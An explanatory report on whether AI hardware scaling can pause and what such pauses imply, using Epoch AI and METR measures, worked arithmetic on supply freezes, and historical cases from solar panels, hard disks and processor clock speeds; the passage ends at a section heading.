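# Temporary Pauses in AI Hardware Scaling and What They Say About Long-Run AI Outcomes

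## What can pause, from chip factories to published results

Hardware scaling is growth in the computing power available for artificial intelligence, through better chips, more chips or both. "Compute" is the amount of calculation that a developer uses or has available. People in the field count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication, or in equivalents of a standard chip, usually the H100 from Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips. AI systems have improved as developers trained them with more compute and more data. In its overview *AI scaling*, Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on the industry, treats this growth in scale as the main feature of AI progress.

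Such growth need not be smooth. A pause, or stall, is a period of months to a few years in which a measured quantity grows far more slowly than its earlier trend, or not at all. Can the growth of AI hardware pause? If it does, or if published AI progress seems to stall, should that change expectations about how capable and dangerous AI will eventually become?

Both depend on which quantity has paused. A chain of separate steps connects a chip factory to a headline about a new model:

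- chip technology, meaning the performance of each chip and the performance that a dollar buys;
- the number of chips that factories produce;
- installed compute, the total computing power of all AI chips in operation;
- the share of that compute that developers spend on training models and on experiments;
- capability, meaning what the best models can do;
- visible progress, the improvement that outsiders can see in released models and published test scores.

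Any of these can pause while the next one on the list keeps growing, and a change in one often takes months to reach the next.

### From chip design to a working data centre

Better chips and more chips have contributed about equally to hardware scaling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, found that the performance of the leading systems grew about 2.5x a year. The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6x a year. If chips had not improved, the growth in their number would still have made these systems 60% more powerful each year.

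Progress in chip technology has already paused on its own. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power bought by an average dollar of chip spending grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, compared with an average of about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025. Spending kept rising during the pause. Quarterly spending on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips grew about tenfold, from $1.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $18.9 billion in the second quarter of 2024, in constant 2025 dollars. Data on price and performance alone would have missed this growth. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, then took over most new spending, and performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year.

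A chip adds nothing to installed compute until it is running in a data centre. Lead time is the time between the decision to build computing capacity and its first use, and installation is the last part of it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, put its installation time at about three months in May 2025, and later that year at a matter of weeks. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million of these were operating if chips take one quarter to start work, and about 12 million if they take two. On these rough figures, and assuming one quarter, a complete stop in sales at the end of 2025 would have left 4 million H100-equivalents still to install, and installed compute would still have risen by 25% over the next three months.

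### From installed compute to a more capable model

Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on large amounts of data. The final training run produces the model a company releases. Experiments are the trial runs and tests researchers use to learn which methods work before they commit to that final run. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question.

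The final training run takes a small part of a developer's R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax in partly later periods. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data, and models that the companies never released. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures measure money rather than calculations performed. Still, a developer with a fixed number of chips can apparently enlarge its final runs somewhat by cutting other work, though it would learn less from experiments.

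The leading developers' compute can also grow faster than the world's. OpenAI used only about 10–15% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. If two companies hold 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Until then, slower growth in world supply need not mean slower growth for them. Conversely, a company's training can slow during a hardware boom if it is short of chips for paying customers and moves some from research to inference.

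Training compute can fall from one flagship model to the next. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But the company's spending on research compute was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A chart of final training runs alone would show the drop but not this growth.

Capability can keep growing through such periods because of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that produce a more capable model from the same compute. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an older essay, cites a 2022 estimate that the training compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, had halved about every nine months, with wide uncertainty. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic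 progress. If a developer triples its training compute and doubles the efficiency of its methods, effective compute rises sixfold. If training compute then stays the same and the methods double in efficiency again, effective compute still doubles.

It is disputed how far better methods could sustain AI progress during a hardware pause, because developing those methods may itself depend on hardware. Epoch AI's essay suggests that algorithmic progress may come partly from theoretical insight, which needs few chips, and partly from ideas that work only at large scale or from testing many candidate methods, both of which need compute. Epoch AI tentatively favours hardware as the underlying driver, partly because algorithms and hardware have contributed at similar rates in fields as different as chess engines and mathematical optimisation. If that view is right, a hardware pause would also slow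 algorithmic progress, but after a delay.

### From capability to published results

The time horizon is one of two measures of capability that recur in the debate about stalls. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, fit a curve of the model's success rate against the human time, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A horizon of two hours means that the model is expected to succeed half the time on such tasks when they take experts two hours. It does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours,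 or that it can do any two-hour job.

Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but Epoch AI intends equal steps to mark equal gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying statistical model, which contains no information about dates or compute. A flat stretch in the ECI would therefore come from test results, not from an assumption about hardware.

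Published scores can flatten while capability grows. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models get nearly everything right and further improvement no longer registers. The ECI exists largely to get around this problem by linking old tests to harder new ones. METR has had the same difficulty. In early September 2026, the newest entry on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page was still dated 8 May, when METR also warned that its current tasks give unreliable values above 16 hours. METR also has limited staff time and skips some releases. Its chart went nearly four months without a new point because of these limits on measurement. By November, Epoch AI had newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of the ECI.

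Release decisions add a further delay. Companies use the research compute for a model several months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched spending to models released one quarter later. A model that a company keeps private adds to capability without adding to visible progress. Published scores can also overstate progress, because developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks, which raises its scores by more than its ability.

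### Slower growth and a halt in supply

News of a "freeze" in chip supply can mean that the number of chips added each quarter has stopped growing, or that no chips are being added at all. In the first case, total installed compute still grows, because new chips keep adding to it. It stops growing only in the second case.

A worked example shows the size of the difference. New capacity has been growing about 2.5x a year, on Epoch AI's figures. Assume steady exponential growth at that rate and no retirement of old chips, and set installed compute today at 1. After t years on trend it stands at 2.5^t. The rate of additions is the slope of that curve, ln(2.5) × 2.5^t, where ln is the natural logarithm. Today's rate is therefore ln(2.5), or 0.916 a year. If additions freeze at this level for a year, the calculation is:

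1 + 0.916 × 1 = 1.916

Installed compute has risen by about 92%. On trend it would have reached 2.5, a rise of 150%.

A spending freeze would be even milder, because each dollar buys more computing power as chips improve. The table includes this case, with performance per dollar rising 49% a year, the rate Epoch measured for 2023–2025.

| Installed compute (today = 1) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
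|---|---|---|---|
| Additions grow 2.5x a year | 2.50 | 6.25 | 15.6 |
| Spending frozen, chips still improve | 2.13 | 3.80 | 6.30 |
| Additions frozen | 1.92 | 2.83 | 3.75 |
| Supply halted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the amount added each year stays fixed, the total grows by 92% in the first year, 48% in the second and 32% in the third. The effect of a freeze builds up over time, so a short freeze is easy to miss in the total.

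Retiring old chips makes little difference over one year. Chips probably last three to six years, according to Epoch AI, and when the stock is growing rapidly, only a small part of it is that old. Even if operators scrapped every chip after three years, holding additions at a constant rate for a year would still raise installed compute by about 88%. If the freeze lasted many years, retirements would eventually offset the new chips.

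### What can follow a pause

Growth can resume after a pause in three ways. In a full catch-up, the quantity returns to the path it would have followed without the pause. In a lasting delay, growth resumes at its old rate but from a lower level, so every later milestone comes late by the length of the pause. In a lasting slowdown, growth resumes at a permanently lower rate. The table applies each pattern to a quantity that doubles every year until year 2 and then stands still for a year. In the slowdown, it then grows by 50% a year.

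| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Full catch-up | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Lasting delay | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Lasting slowdown | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13.5 |

The quantity reaches a milestone of 32 in year 5, either without a pause or after a pause with a full catch-up. A lasting delay moves the date to year 6, and a lasting slowdown moves it to shortly after year 8. The slowdown delays each higher milestone by more, so a level of 64 comes almost four years late.

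These differences matter for response time, which is the calendar time left for research, law and institutions to prepare before a given dangerous capability arrives. In year 3, an observer cannot tell from the series alone which pattern will follow, because all three have the same numbers up to that point. The observer would need other information, such as the cause of the pause or the orders buyers have already placed.

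Even the first year of recovery may not show whether a pause has caused a lasting delay or a lasting slowdown. In year 4 the lasting delay stands at 8 and the lasting slowdown at 6, so the first is one third higher. Measurements of AI hardware often have at least that much uncertainty. For example, Epoch AI's range for the computing power of the Nvidia B300 chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 is 1.16 to 1.61 million H100-equivalents, and the top of that range is nearly 40% above the bottom.

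How much a stall should change anyone's beliefs depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the stall is under one hypothesis than under another. If a flat year is equally probable before a lasting delay and before a lasting slowdown, the ratio is one, and the flat year gives no reason to favour either.

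## Earlier hardware pauses and what followed them

Older pauses are useful because their aftermath is on record. Solar panel prices stopped falling in 2004 and were back on their long-run trend by 2012. Hard disk prices nearly doubled after floods in Thailand in 2011, and Backblaze, an online backup company, waited two years before it could buy storage at the old price again. Processor clock speeds levelled off in about 2004 and have risen little since.

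### Solar panels, 2004 to 2009

A solar panel, or module, turns sunlight into electricity, usually in thin slices of purified silicon. The industry quotes its price in dollars per watt of peak output. From 1979 to 2010 the average price followed an 80% learning curve, meaning that each doubling of cumulative output (all the panels ever made, in watts) left the price at 80% of its previous level. Reichelstein and Sahoo (2015), in *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules*, credit the finding to Richard Swanson, the founder of the panel maker SunPower. As a formula:

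P = P₀ × 0.8^d

Here P₀ is the starting price and d is the number of times cumulative output has doubled since. Ten doublings cut the price by 89%. Other estimates of the rate are close to Swanson's. Candelise (2012), in *Cost Methodologies Project*, lists eight studies that put the price drop per doubling between 18.4% and 22%.

The formula does not include time as a variable. If output doubles in a year when the price stays flat, the price implied by the curve still drops by 20%, and a gap opens between the actual and implied prices.

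Such a gap opened in 2004. The price of solar panels then stayed at roughly $3.50 to $4.00 a watt until the third quarter of 2008, according to *Re-considering the Economics of Photovoltaic Power* by Bazilian, Onyeji and colleagues. The paper gives two reasons. Germany and then Spain paid so much for solar electricity that developers could afford panels at that price. A shortage of purified silicon, or polysilicon, also limited how many panels factories could make, so manufacturers had little need to compete on price.

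Bernreuter Research's *Why China dominates the global polysilicon market* traces the shortage to the 1990s, when solar companies relied on scrap silicon from the computer chip industry. A 1999 study for the European Commission warned that they would face a shortage towards 2005. Silicon producers had previously suffered from expanding ahead of demand for chips, so they hesitated to build more plants without firm commitments. Solar companies hesitated to pay in advance because the open-market price was low. Demand then surged in 2004 after Germany reformed its subsidy law. A new silicon plant can easily take three years to engineer, build and start up, so new supply could not arrive before about 2007. Meanwhile, the solar industry's use of silicon rose from about 4,000 tonnes in 2000 to 30,000 tonnes in 2007, according to *The impact of policy on technology innovation and cost reduction* (Gambhir,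 Gross and Green, 2014).

The spot price, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, rose from about $50 a kilogram to a peak of $475 in April 2008. That peak is from Bernreuter's *Déjà vu on the polysilicon market* (2024); Candelise puts it above $500. Few manufacturers can have paid that much for all their silicon. Even at 7 grams a watt, which the industry reached only later, silicon at $475 a kilogram would have cost $3.33 a watt, most of the price of a panel. Many companies had instead made large advance payments to secure long-term contracts.

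Panel technology kept improving during these years. Silicon use fell from around 13 grams a watt in the early 2000s to 7 grams, and Candelise credits the shortage with encouraging some of the research behind this. As the shortage was ending, the electronics magazine Elektor quoted an industry executive, Van der Leun, as saying that costs had continued to fall by 7 to 10% a year but that scarce silicon had kept the benefit from reaching buyers. He expected consumer prices to drop by 20% in 2009.

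It is less clear whether the total cost of making a panel fell. Figures in Bazilian and colleagues put the operating margins of the 18 largest listed solar companies between 14.6% and 16.3% from 2005 to 2008. If the price of a panel was flat and the margin barely moved, the total cost per watt was nearly flat too. Much of what manufacturers saved on processing and materials must have gone to pay for more expensive silicon, and the savings became visible once silicon was cheap again.

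Spain's solar subsidy scheme ended abruptly in September 2008. World demand for panels still grew from 6.7 gigawatts in 2008 to 7.7 in 2009, but the industry now had enough silicon for 8.5 gigawatts, plus 1.6 gigawatts of thin-film panels, which need little or no silicon. Supply therefore exceeded demand by about 30%. Manufacturers halved their price from $4.00 to $2.00 a watt and still made an operating profit.

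| | Panel price per watt | Silicon spot price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | about $3.00 (2003) | about $40 |
| 2008 | $3.88 | $475 (April) |
| 2010 | about $1.70 | $55 |
| Early 2012 | $0.85 to $1.01 | under $27 |

Bazilian and colleagues calculate that a price of $3.00 in 2003 would have fallen to $1.01 by early 2012 if it had followed the learning curve throughout. In April 2012, established Chinese manufacturers charged $0.85 for one common type of panel, and manufacturers elsewhere charged $1.01 for another. After almost five flat years and about three and a half years of rapid decline, prices were at or below the old trend.

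Rising output made this possible. The world installed 28.7 gigawatts of panels in 2011, ten times as much as in 2007. While prices paused, factories kept gaining experience and scale, and the price implied by the curve fell with each doubling. Some projects may still have been lost for good, because buyers who could not afford panels at $4.00 did not build in those years, and the later fall in price does not show how many.

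### How observers read the solar pause

While the price stayed flat, governments subsidising solar power had to decide whether to continue. Nemet (2008), in *Interpreting Interim Deviations from Cost Projections for Publicly Supported Energy Technologies*, explained that they could keep paying on the assumption that the cost increases would pass, or stop in case the technology was a dead end that would cost billions. *Interim monitoring of cost dynamics for publicly supported energy technologies* (Nemet, 2009) compared recent costs with the range that earlier forecasts allowed, and found that the costs of wind power were within that range but those of solar power were not. It also found that the estimated cost of the subsidies varied more than tenfold depending on which years an analyst used to fit the trend.

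The comparison correctly showed that solar prices had left their trend, but a government could not have used it to predict that they would return. The price of a panel halved in the year the second paper appeared.

Long-range forecasts from the same period were far too pessimistic. According to Gambhir and colleagues, studies from about 2007 and 2008, which combined learning curves with expert opinion, treated $1 a watt as realistic by 2030. The price of standard panels fell below $1 in late 2011. Swanson had predicted in 2006 that this would happen by 2012. Earlier forecasts had been too optimistic. Candelise cites a 1986 engineering assessment that projected a production cost of $1.50 a watt for 2000, when the actual average price was $5.05.

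Swanson's success owed something to luck, because part of the later fall came from excess factory capacity. Reichelstein and Sahoo separated the two effects by estimating what they call the economically sustainable price, the price at which a manufacturer just recovers all its costs over time:

sustainable price = w + f + c × Δ

Here w is the cost of materials, labour and other inputs for one more watt, f is the fixed cost of operating the factory, c is the yearly cost of the machinery and Δ is an adjustment for corporate tax. Once a factory exists, its owner has already paid for the machinery and must pay the fixed costs in any case, so it makes sense to keep producing as long as the price covers w. In a glut, the market price can therefore fall well below the sustainable price and stay there until demand grows or factories close.

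Reichelstein and Sahoo estimated these costs from company accounts. The sustainable price closely matched the price companies charged from 2008 to 2010, but the two diverged from late 2011. In an April 2015 version of their paper, which used ten manufacturers with 35% of the market, they put the sustainable price at $1.19 a watt at the end of 2012. Companies were charging about $0.80, a third less, and the industry was making heavy losses. Prices recovered somewhat in late 2013.

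By 2012 the price had fully caught up with its old trend, but it overstated the technology's recovery. Production costs were at least well on their way back to the old trend, but on the $1.19 estimate they may not have fully reached it. Differences in samples and inflation adjustments make a close comparison unsafe. Costs were falling faster than before. Reichelstein and Sahoo found that the core manufacturing cost dropped by 26% with each doubling of output.

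The construction delays that caused the shortage also caused the glut. Bernreuter Research counted 11 silicon plants worldwide in 2004 and 61 in 2010. When the price collapsed, many more were already under construction and too expensive to abandon. The industry shut more than 40 plants between late 2010 and early 2013.

### Hard disks after the floods in Thailand

The cost of hard disk storage fell for decades before 2011. *Farming Hard Drives* (Klein, 2013) gives a cost of over $1 million per gigabyte in 1981 and less than $0.05 in 2011, an average fall of about 43% a year. Klein worked for Backblaze, which stored customers' files for a flat fee of $5 a month and depended on this decline to stay profitable.

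In October 2011, floods covered the industrial area north of Bangkok, where manufacturers made many of the world's hard drives. The water reached 1.8 metres at a factory of Western Digital, one of the two largest producers, and stayed for more than a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand’s Flood*. Backblaze paid about $130 for a 3-terabyte drive in September, or $0.044 per gigabyte. In November the same drive cost $249, or $0.083 per gigabyte, an increase of 88%.

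Backblaze limited the rise in its costs by switching brands, removing external drives from their cases, and asking friends and customers to buy drives on its behalf. Its average cost across all purchases peaked at $0.064 per gigabyte and did not return to $0.044 until September 2013. Over those two years it spent $2.31 million on drives. Klein estimated that it would have spent $1.78 million if the cost had kept falling at about its historical rate.

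Early forecasts that the market would recover in three months to a year were too optimistic. By the summer of 2012, some analysts expected prices not to return to their old level until 2014, according to a report quoted in the blog post *Storage roundup July 2012* (2012). Western Digital said in the same period that its factories had recovered faster than expected. Factory output and customer prices were recovering at different speeds, so an observer could have supported either an optimistic or a pessimistic view by citing only one of them.

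Hard drive prices were still behind their earlier trend when they returned to their pre-flood level, because they used to fall every year. Had that decline continued, Backblaze would have been paying far less than $0.044 per gigabyte by September 2013. Some people nonetheless read the return as the end of the episode. Iyer's *HDDs Return to Pre-Flood Prices* reported that average retail prices had risen from $0.055 to $0.095 per gigabyte and then fallen back, and advised readers that it was a good time to buy.

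The size of that difference depends on a second change, which began before the flood. The cost of storage falls mainly because engineers fit more data onto each disk surface. Western Digital told journalists in 2012 that growth in this density had slowed from 40% to 20% a year because the recording method in use was approaching its limit. It thought a new method, which applies energy to the disk surface while writing, might restore the 40% rate. *Storage roundup July 2012* remarked that the company played down the slowdown as temporary and drew its chart on a scale that made the change look small.

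The effects of the flood and of slower density growth can be compared with simple arithmetic. Assume that cost per gigabyte falls in proportion as density rises, with the same number of disks in each drive and the same profit margin. Starting from Backblaze's $0.044 in September 2011, the cost two years later would have been:

- $0.022 if density had grown by 40% a year;
- $0.031 if density had grown by 20% a year and there had been no flood;
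- $0.044 in fact.

The difference between $0.031 and $0.044 reflects the flood and other market conditions, such as the mergers that left two companies in control of the industry, while the difference between $0.022 and $0.031 reflects slower technical progress. In September 2013, the effect of the flood and market conditions was slightly larger, and it was much easier to notice because anyone could connect a jump in prices with pictures of flooded factories.

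Over a longer period, the slowdown matters more than a temporary pause. Suppose the flood had held density and cost still for two years and the 40% rate had then resumed. Storage would have cost 1.96 times as much from then on as it would have without the pause. Under a permanent slowdown to 20%, the multiple grows each year, passing 1.96 after about four and a half years and reaching 4.7 after ten.

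The 40% rate did not return in the following decade. The largest drives held 4 terabytes in 2012 and 24 terabytes in late 2023, an increase of about 18% a year that came partly from fitting more disks into each drive. Seagate, Western Digital's main rival, began selling drives with heat-assisted recording in volume only in 2024. The company had correctly predicted the next technology but expected it too soon.

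Klein considered this possibility in 2013. Looking back at the forecasts, none of which had extended to two years, he asked whether the floods alone explained the delay, or whether mergers and the move from desktop computers to tablets had permanently changed the trend. He left the question open, although density figures that would have helped answer it had been public for more than a year.

### Processor clock speeds since 2004

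A processor carries out its operations in step with an internal clock, and for decades a faster clock was the simplest way to make a computer faster. Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 ran at 5 megahertz, or 5 million cycles a second. Its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, which was 760 times as fast and meant growth of about 29% a year.

Smaller transistors made this possible. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how engineers could shrink a transistor so that it became faster without making the chip hotter. Their rule, now known as Dennard scaling, follows from the formula for the power that a transistor uses as it switches on and off:

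power = C × V² × f

C is the capacitance, which measures how much electric charge the transistor must move for each volt. V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Suppose engineers reduce the voltage and every dimension to 0.7 of their former values. C also falls to 0.7, and the smaller transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Since twice as many of these transistors fit on the same area, the power per square millimetre does not change. Each generation of chips had twice as many transistors and a 40% faster clock, and needed no better cooling.

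The scheme depends on lowering the voltage each time, and by the early 2000s engineers could no longer do that safely. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. If designers lower the supply voltage, they must also lower the threshold, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely. At room temperature, every 60 to 100 millivolts taken off the threshold lets roughly ten times as much current leak through when the transistor is supposed to be off. Supply voltages were already near one volt, so engineers had little room to lower them further. The insulating layer under the gate had also become only a few atoms thick, which let even more current leak.

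The table shows how one further generation changes the heat from a chip when every transistor is switching. It leaves out leakage, which adds more heat.

| Change over one generation | Voltage falls too | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage fixed, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 1 |
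| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

At a fixed voltage, three more generations of rising clock speeds would have multiplied the heat from each square millimetre of chip by eight, which is more than any ordinary computer could have removed. Even at a constant clock speed, designers had to save power elsewhere, for example by switching off idle parts of the chip.

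Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* says clock speeds have been flat since 2004 because gates cannot become any narrower. Very small gates contribute by leaking current, but heat is the more general explanation. Speeds have also risen slowly since then. Intel sold a desktop processor in 2023 that could reach 6 gigahertz, which implies growth of about 2.4% a year since the Pentium 4. Had the earlier trend continued, speeds would have reached several hundred gigahertz by 2023.

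Intel treated the limit as lasting. In May 2004 it cancelled the planned successors to the Pentium 4 and turned to chips with two processors, or cores. The same power formula explains the choice. Within a certain range, a slower clock also allows a lower voltage, so power falls roughly with the cube of the frequency. A core running at 80% of full speed needs about half the power (0.8³ = 0.51). Two such cores use about as much power as one at full speed and can together do 60% more work.

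They do so only if the work can be divided. If a fraction p of a program can run in parallel on N cores and the rest must run step by step, the gain in speed is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Under Amdahl's law, a program that is 90% parallel runs less than ten times as fast on a thousand cores, while one that is 99.9% parallel runs about 500 times as fast. Much everyday software is not parallel enough for extra cores to make up for the end of faster clocks.

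Computer graphics was among the exceptions, because a computer can work out the colour of many points in a picture at the same time. Graphics processors, or GPUs, had long devoted their transistors to large numbers of simple cores. Such chips are equally well suited to training neural networks, because training consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result can be calculated separately. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used two graphics cards made for video games to train AlexNet, an image-recognition system that drew wide attention to neural networks.

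Transistors continued to shrink, and GPU designers used the smaller transistors to add cores. According to Asterisk, this is mainly why the number of operations per second that a GPU can perform has doubled about every two years. The essay also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train the leading models grew about 100-million-fold between 2012 and 2023, all of it after clock speeds had levelled off. Developers have since expanded data centres the same way, by adding chips, and the number of chips has grown as fast as the performance of each.

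The cost of a transistor also stopped falling, in 2011, and has since risen, according to figures that Asterisk cites from the consultancy International Business Strategies. Yet AI chips' computing power per dollar has continued to improve, according to Epoch AI's data for 2023 to 2025. Designers can make better use of each transistor for one kind of task, for instance with circuits that only multiply tables of numbers.

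Extrapolating from one limited component to the whole system can easily mislead. An essay in Asterisk pointed out that the speed at which chips exchange data with their memory had grown only 30-fold in twenty years, while their peak calculating speed had grown 90,000-fold. In the essay's most pessimistic scenario, memory would limit the growth of usable training compute to threefold by 2030, and a GPT-5 would not arrive until 2040. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in 2025, though the name alone proves little about compute. The essay had also listed ways around the memory limit, including stacked memory and training methods that fetch data less often.

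### Shortages and physical limits

The three cases involve two kinds of cause, shortages and physical limits. In a shortage, manufacturers know how to make the product but lack some input, such as silicon or a factory that isn't flooded. At a physical limit, the method stops improving at the old rate, and spending more on it will not restore that rate.

| | Solar panels | Hard disks | Processor clocks |
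|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend | Price down 20% per doubling of output | Density up 40% a year | Frequency up 29% a year |
| Cause of the pause | Silicon shortage, generous subsidies | Flood, plus a recording method near its limit | Heat, once voltage stopped falling |
| Length | Almost five years | Two years for price; over a decade for density | About two decades so far |
| What followed | Full catch-up in price | Lasting slowdown in density | Lasting slowdown in frequency |
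| What kept growing | Output and manufacturing skill | Density, at a lower rate | Transistor counts and parallel chips |

None of the three is a clean example of a lasting delay. The price of disk storage after the flood comes closest, because Backblaze's cost took two years to return to its 2011 level. The delay would have been lasting if density had then resumed growing 40% a year.

A shortage raises the price of the scarce input, and the high profits attract new suppliers. The shortage ends when their factories open, so construction time is a rough guide to how long it will last. Silicon plants took about three years to build, and the spot price of silicon took off in 2005 and collapsed three to five years later. Suppliers can also build too much capacity, which pushes prices below what they can sustain, as happened with solar panels in 2012. The same reasoning applies to the memory chip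 shortage of 2025 and 2026, though memory factories take a different amount of time to build.

A physical limit produces no such jump in price. Nobody in 2004 could have bought a 10-gigahertz desktop processor, even at ten times the price. The limit lasts until engineers find another method, and construction times can't be used to predict when they will.

Substitutes affect how much either kind of pause matters. During the silicon shortage, thin-film panels raised their share of the solar market from 6% in 2005 to 20% in 2009, then lost much of it when silicon became cheap. Parallel chips replaced faster clocks wherever software could use them. Hard disks had no comparable alternative in 2012. Western Digital's chief operating officer estimated that replacing a year's output of disks with flash memory, which stores data on chips, would take 40 new factories costing $10 billion each.

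A pause can also have both causes, and then the shortage tends to get more attention than the technical limit. The flood clearly raised the prices that hard disk buyers paid, while slower density growth appeared only in technical briefings and still had a modest effect on price. A forecaster in 2012 could have correctly predicted the month when disks would be cheap again and still have been badly wrong about the cost of storage in 2020. To detect a hidden limit, an observer needs a measure of the technology that the shortage does not affect. For disks this was density, and for solar panels it was the amount of silicon per watt, which kept falling throughout the pause.

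### How often pauses end each way

These three cases are not enough to estimate how often hardware pauses end in full catch-up. They are famous partly because of how they ended, and people remember a forecast of permanent decline better when it failed. Even if the cases were a random sample of all hardware pauses, one full catch-up in three would leave a 95% range of 7% to 81% for the true share, assuming every share was equally likely beforehand.

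A proper count of past pauses would fix its list of technologies and its definition of a pause before looking at outcomes. It would include products that stalled and then disappeared, for which few people kept collecting data, and it would account for pauses that share a cause. Solar power alone would provide several entries. Candelise notes that its price has alternated between stable periods and rapid falls, with slower progress in the late 1980s and early 1990s and faster progress later in the 1990s. Polysilicon prices swung between shortage and glut every seven to eight years from 1981 to 2004, and began to rise again in mid-2020. During the later shortage, Engineering News' *Solar power's decade of falling costs is thrown into reverse* quoted a developer who expected it to be brief and noted that it was already prompting new silicon factories. Counting each of these pauses as separate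 evidence that pauses end in recovery would give one industry's investment cycle too much weight.

Forecasting methods based on smooth trends handle such swings poorly. *The dynamics of solar PV costs and prices* (Candelise, Winskel and Gross, 2013) found that neither learning curves nor engineering assessments captured the causes of the solar plateau and the fall that followed. Those causes included factory scale, trade practices, company failures and changes in national markets. Even after a pause, a long-run trend may still describe change over decades well, as it did for solar panels, but help little in predicting when changes will come in the next five years.

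The three series also measure different things. Solar and disk prices measure what buyers pay, while disk density and clock frequency measure what engineers can make. None of them corresponds to installed compute. A doubling in the price of AI chips would slow the growth of installed compute if buyers had fixed budgets, but it might not slow it at all if they spent twice as much, as some buyers did during the silicon shortage.

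## The supply of AI hardware in 2026

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly 6x. Growth may have slowed again since 2024, but this second slowdown is not statistically significant and could easily be chance variation between quarters. It may also be a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

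Neither slowdown is a pause in installed compute, which keeps rising even when quarterly additions stop growing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The amount added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers divide Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, mostly using what the company's executives tell investors, and then divide each model's share by an estimated price. To convert these counts into H100-equivalents, they compare each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI, with that of an H100.

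For the B300 in the third quarter of 2025, the calculation looks roughly like this:

$23.3 billion ÷ $43,000 per chip = 541,000 chips

541,000 chips × 2.53 = 1.37 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI uses different methods for other companies. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI combines Broadcom's revenue with a model of what a TPU costs to make. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a sales figure the company disclosed, and for Huawei, on outside analysts.

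Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's chip shipments roughly match the company's own figures. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that outside China the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Epoch AI has revised its estimates for other companies much more. Its *Changelog* records that it raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% in January 2026, and cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March.

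A constant percentage error does not affect the estimated growth rate. If Epoch AI's price for a chip is always 10% too high, its chip count is always about 9% too low. Errors that change over time, such as a wrong price for a new generation of chips, are more serious because they distort growth just when observers most want to know whether it has changed. The timing of sales is also slightly imprecise, because Nvidia's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters. Epoch AI assumes constant sales within each financial quarter and reassigns them by date. *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that are ready to install, not chips in operation.

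### Choosing a baseline

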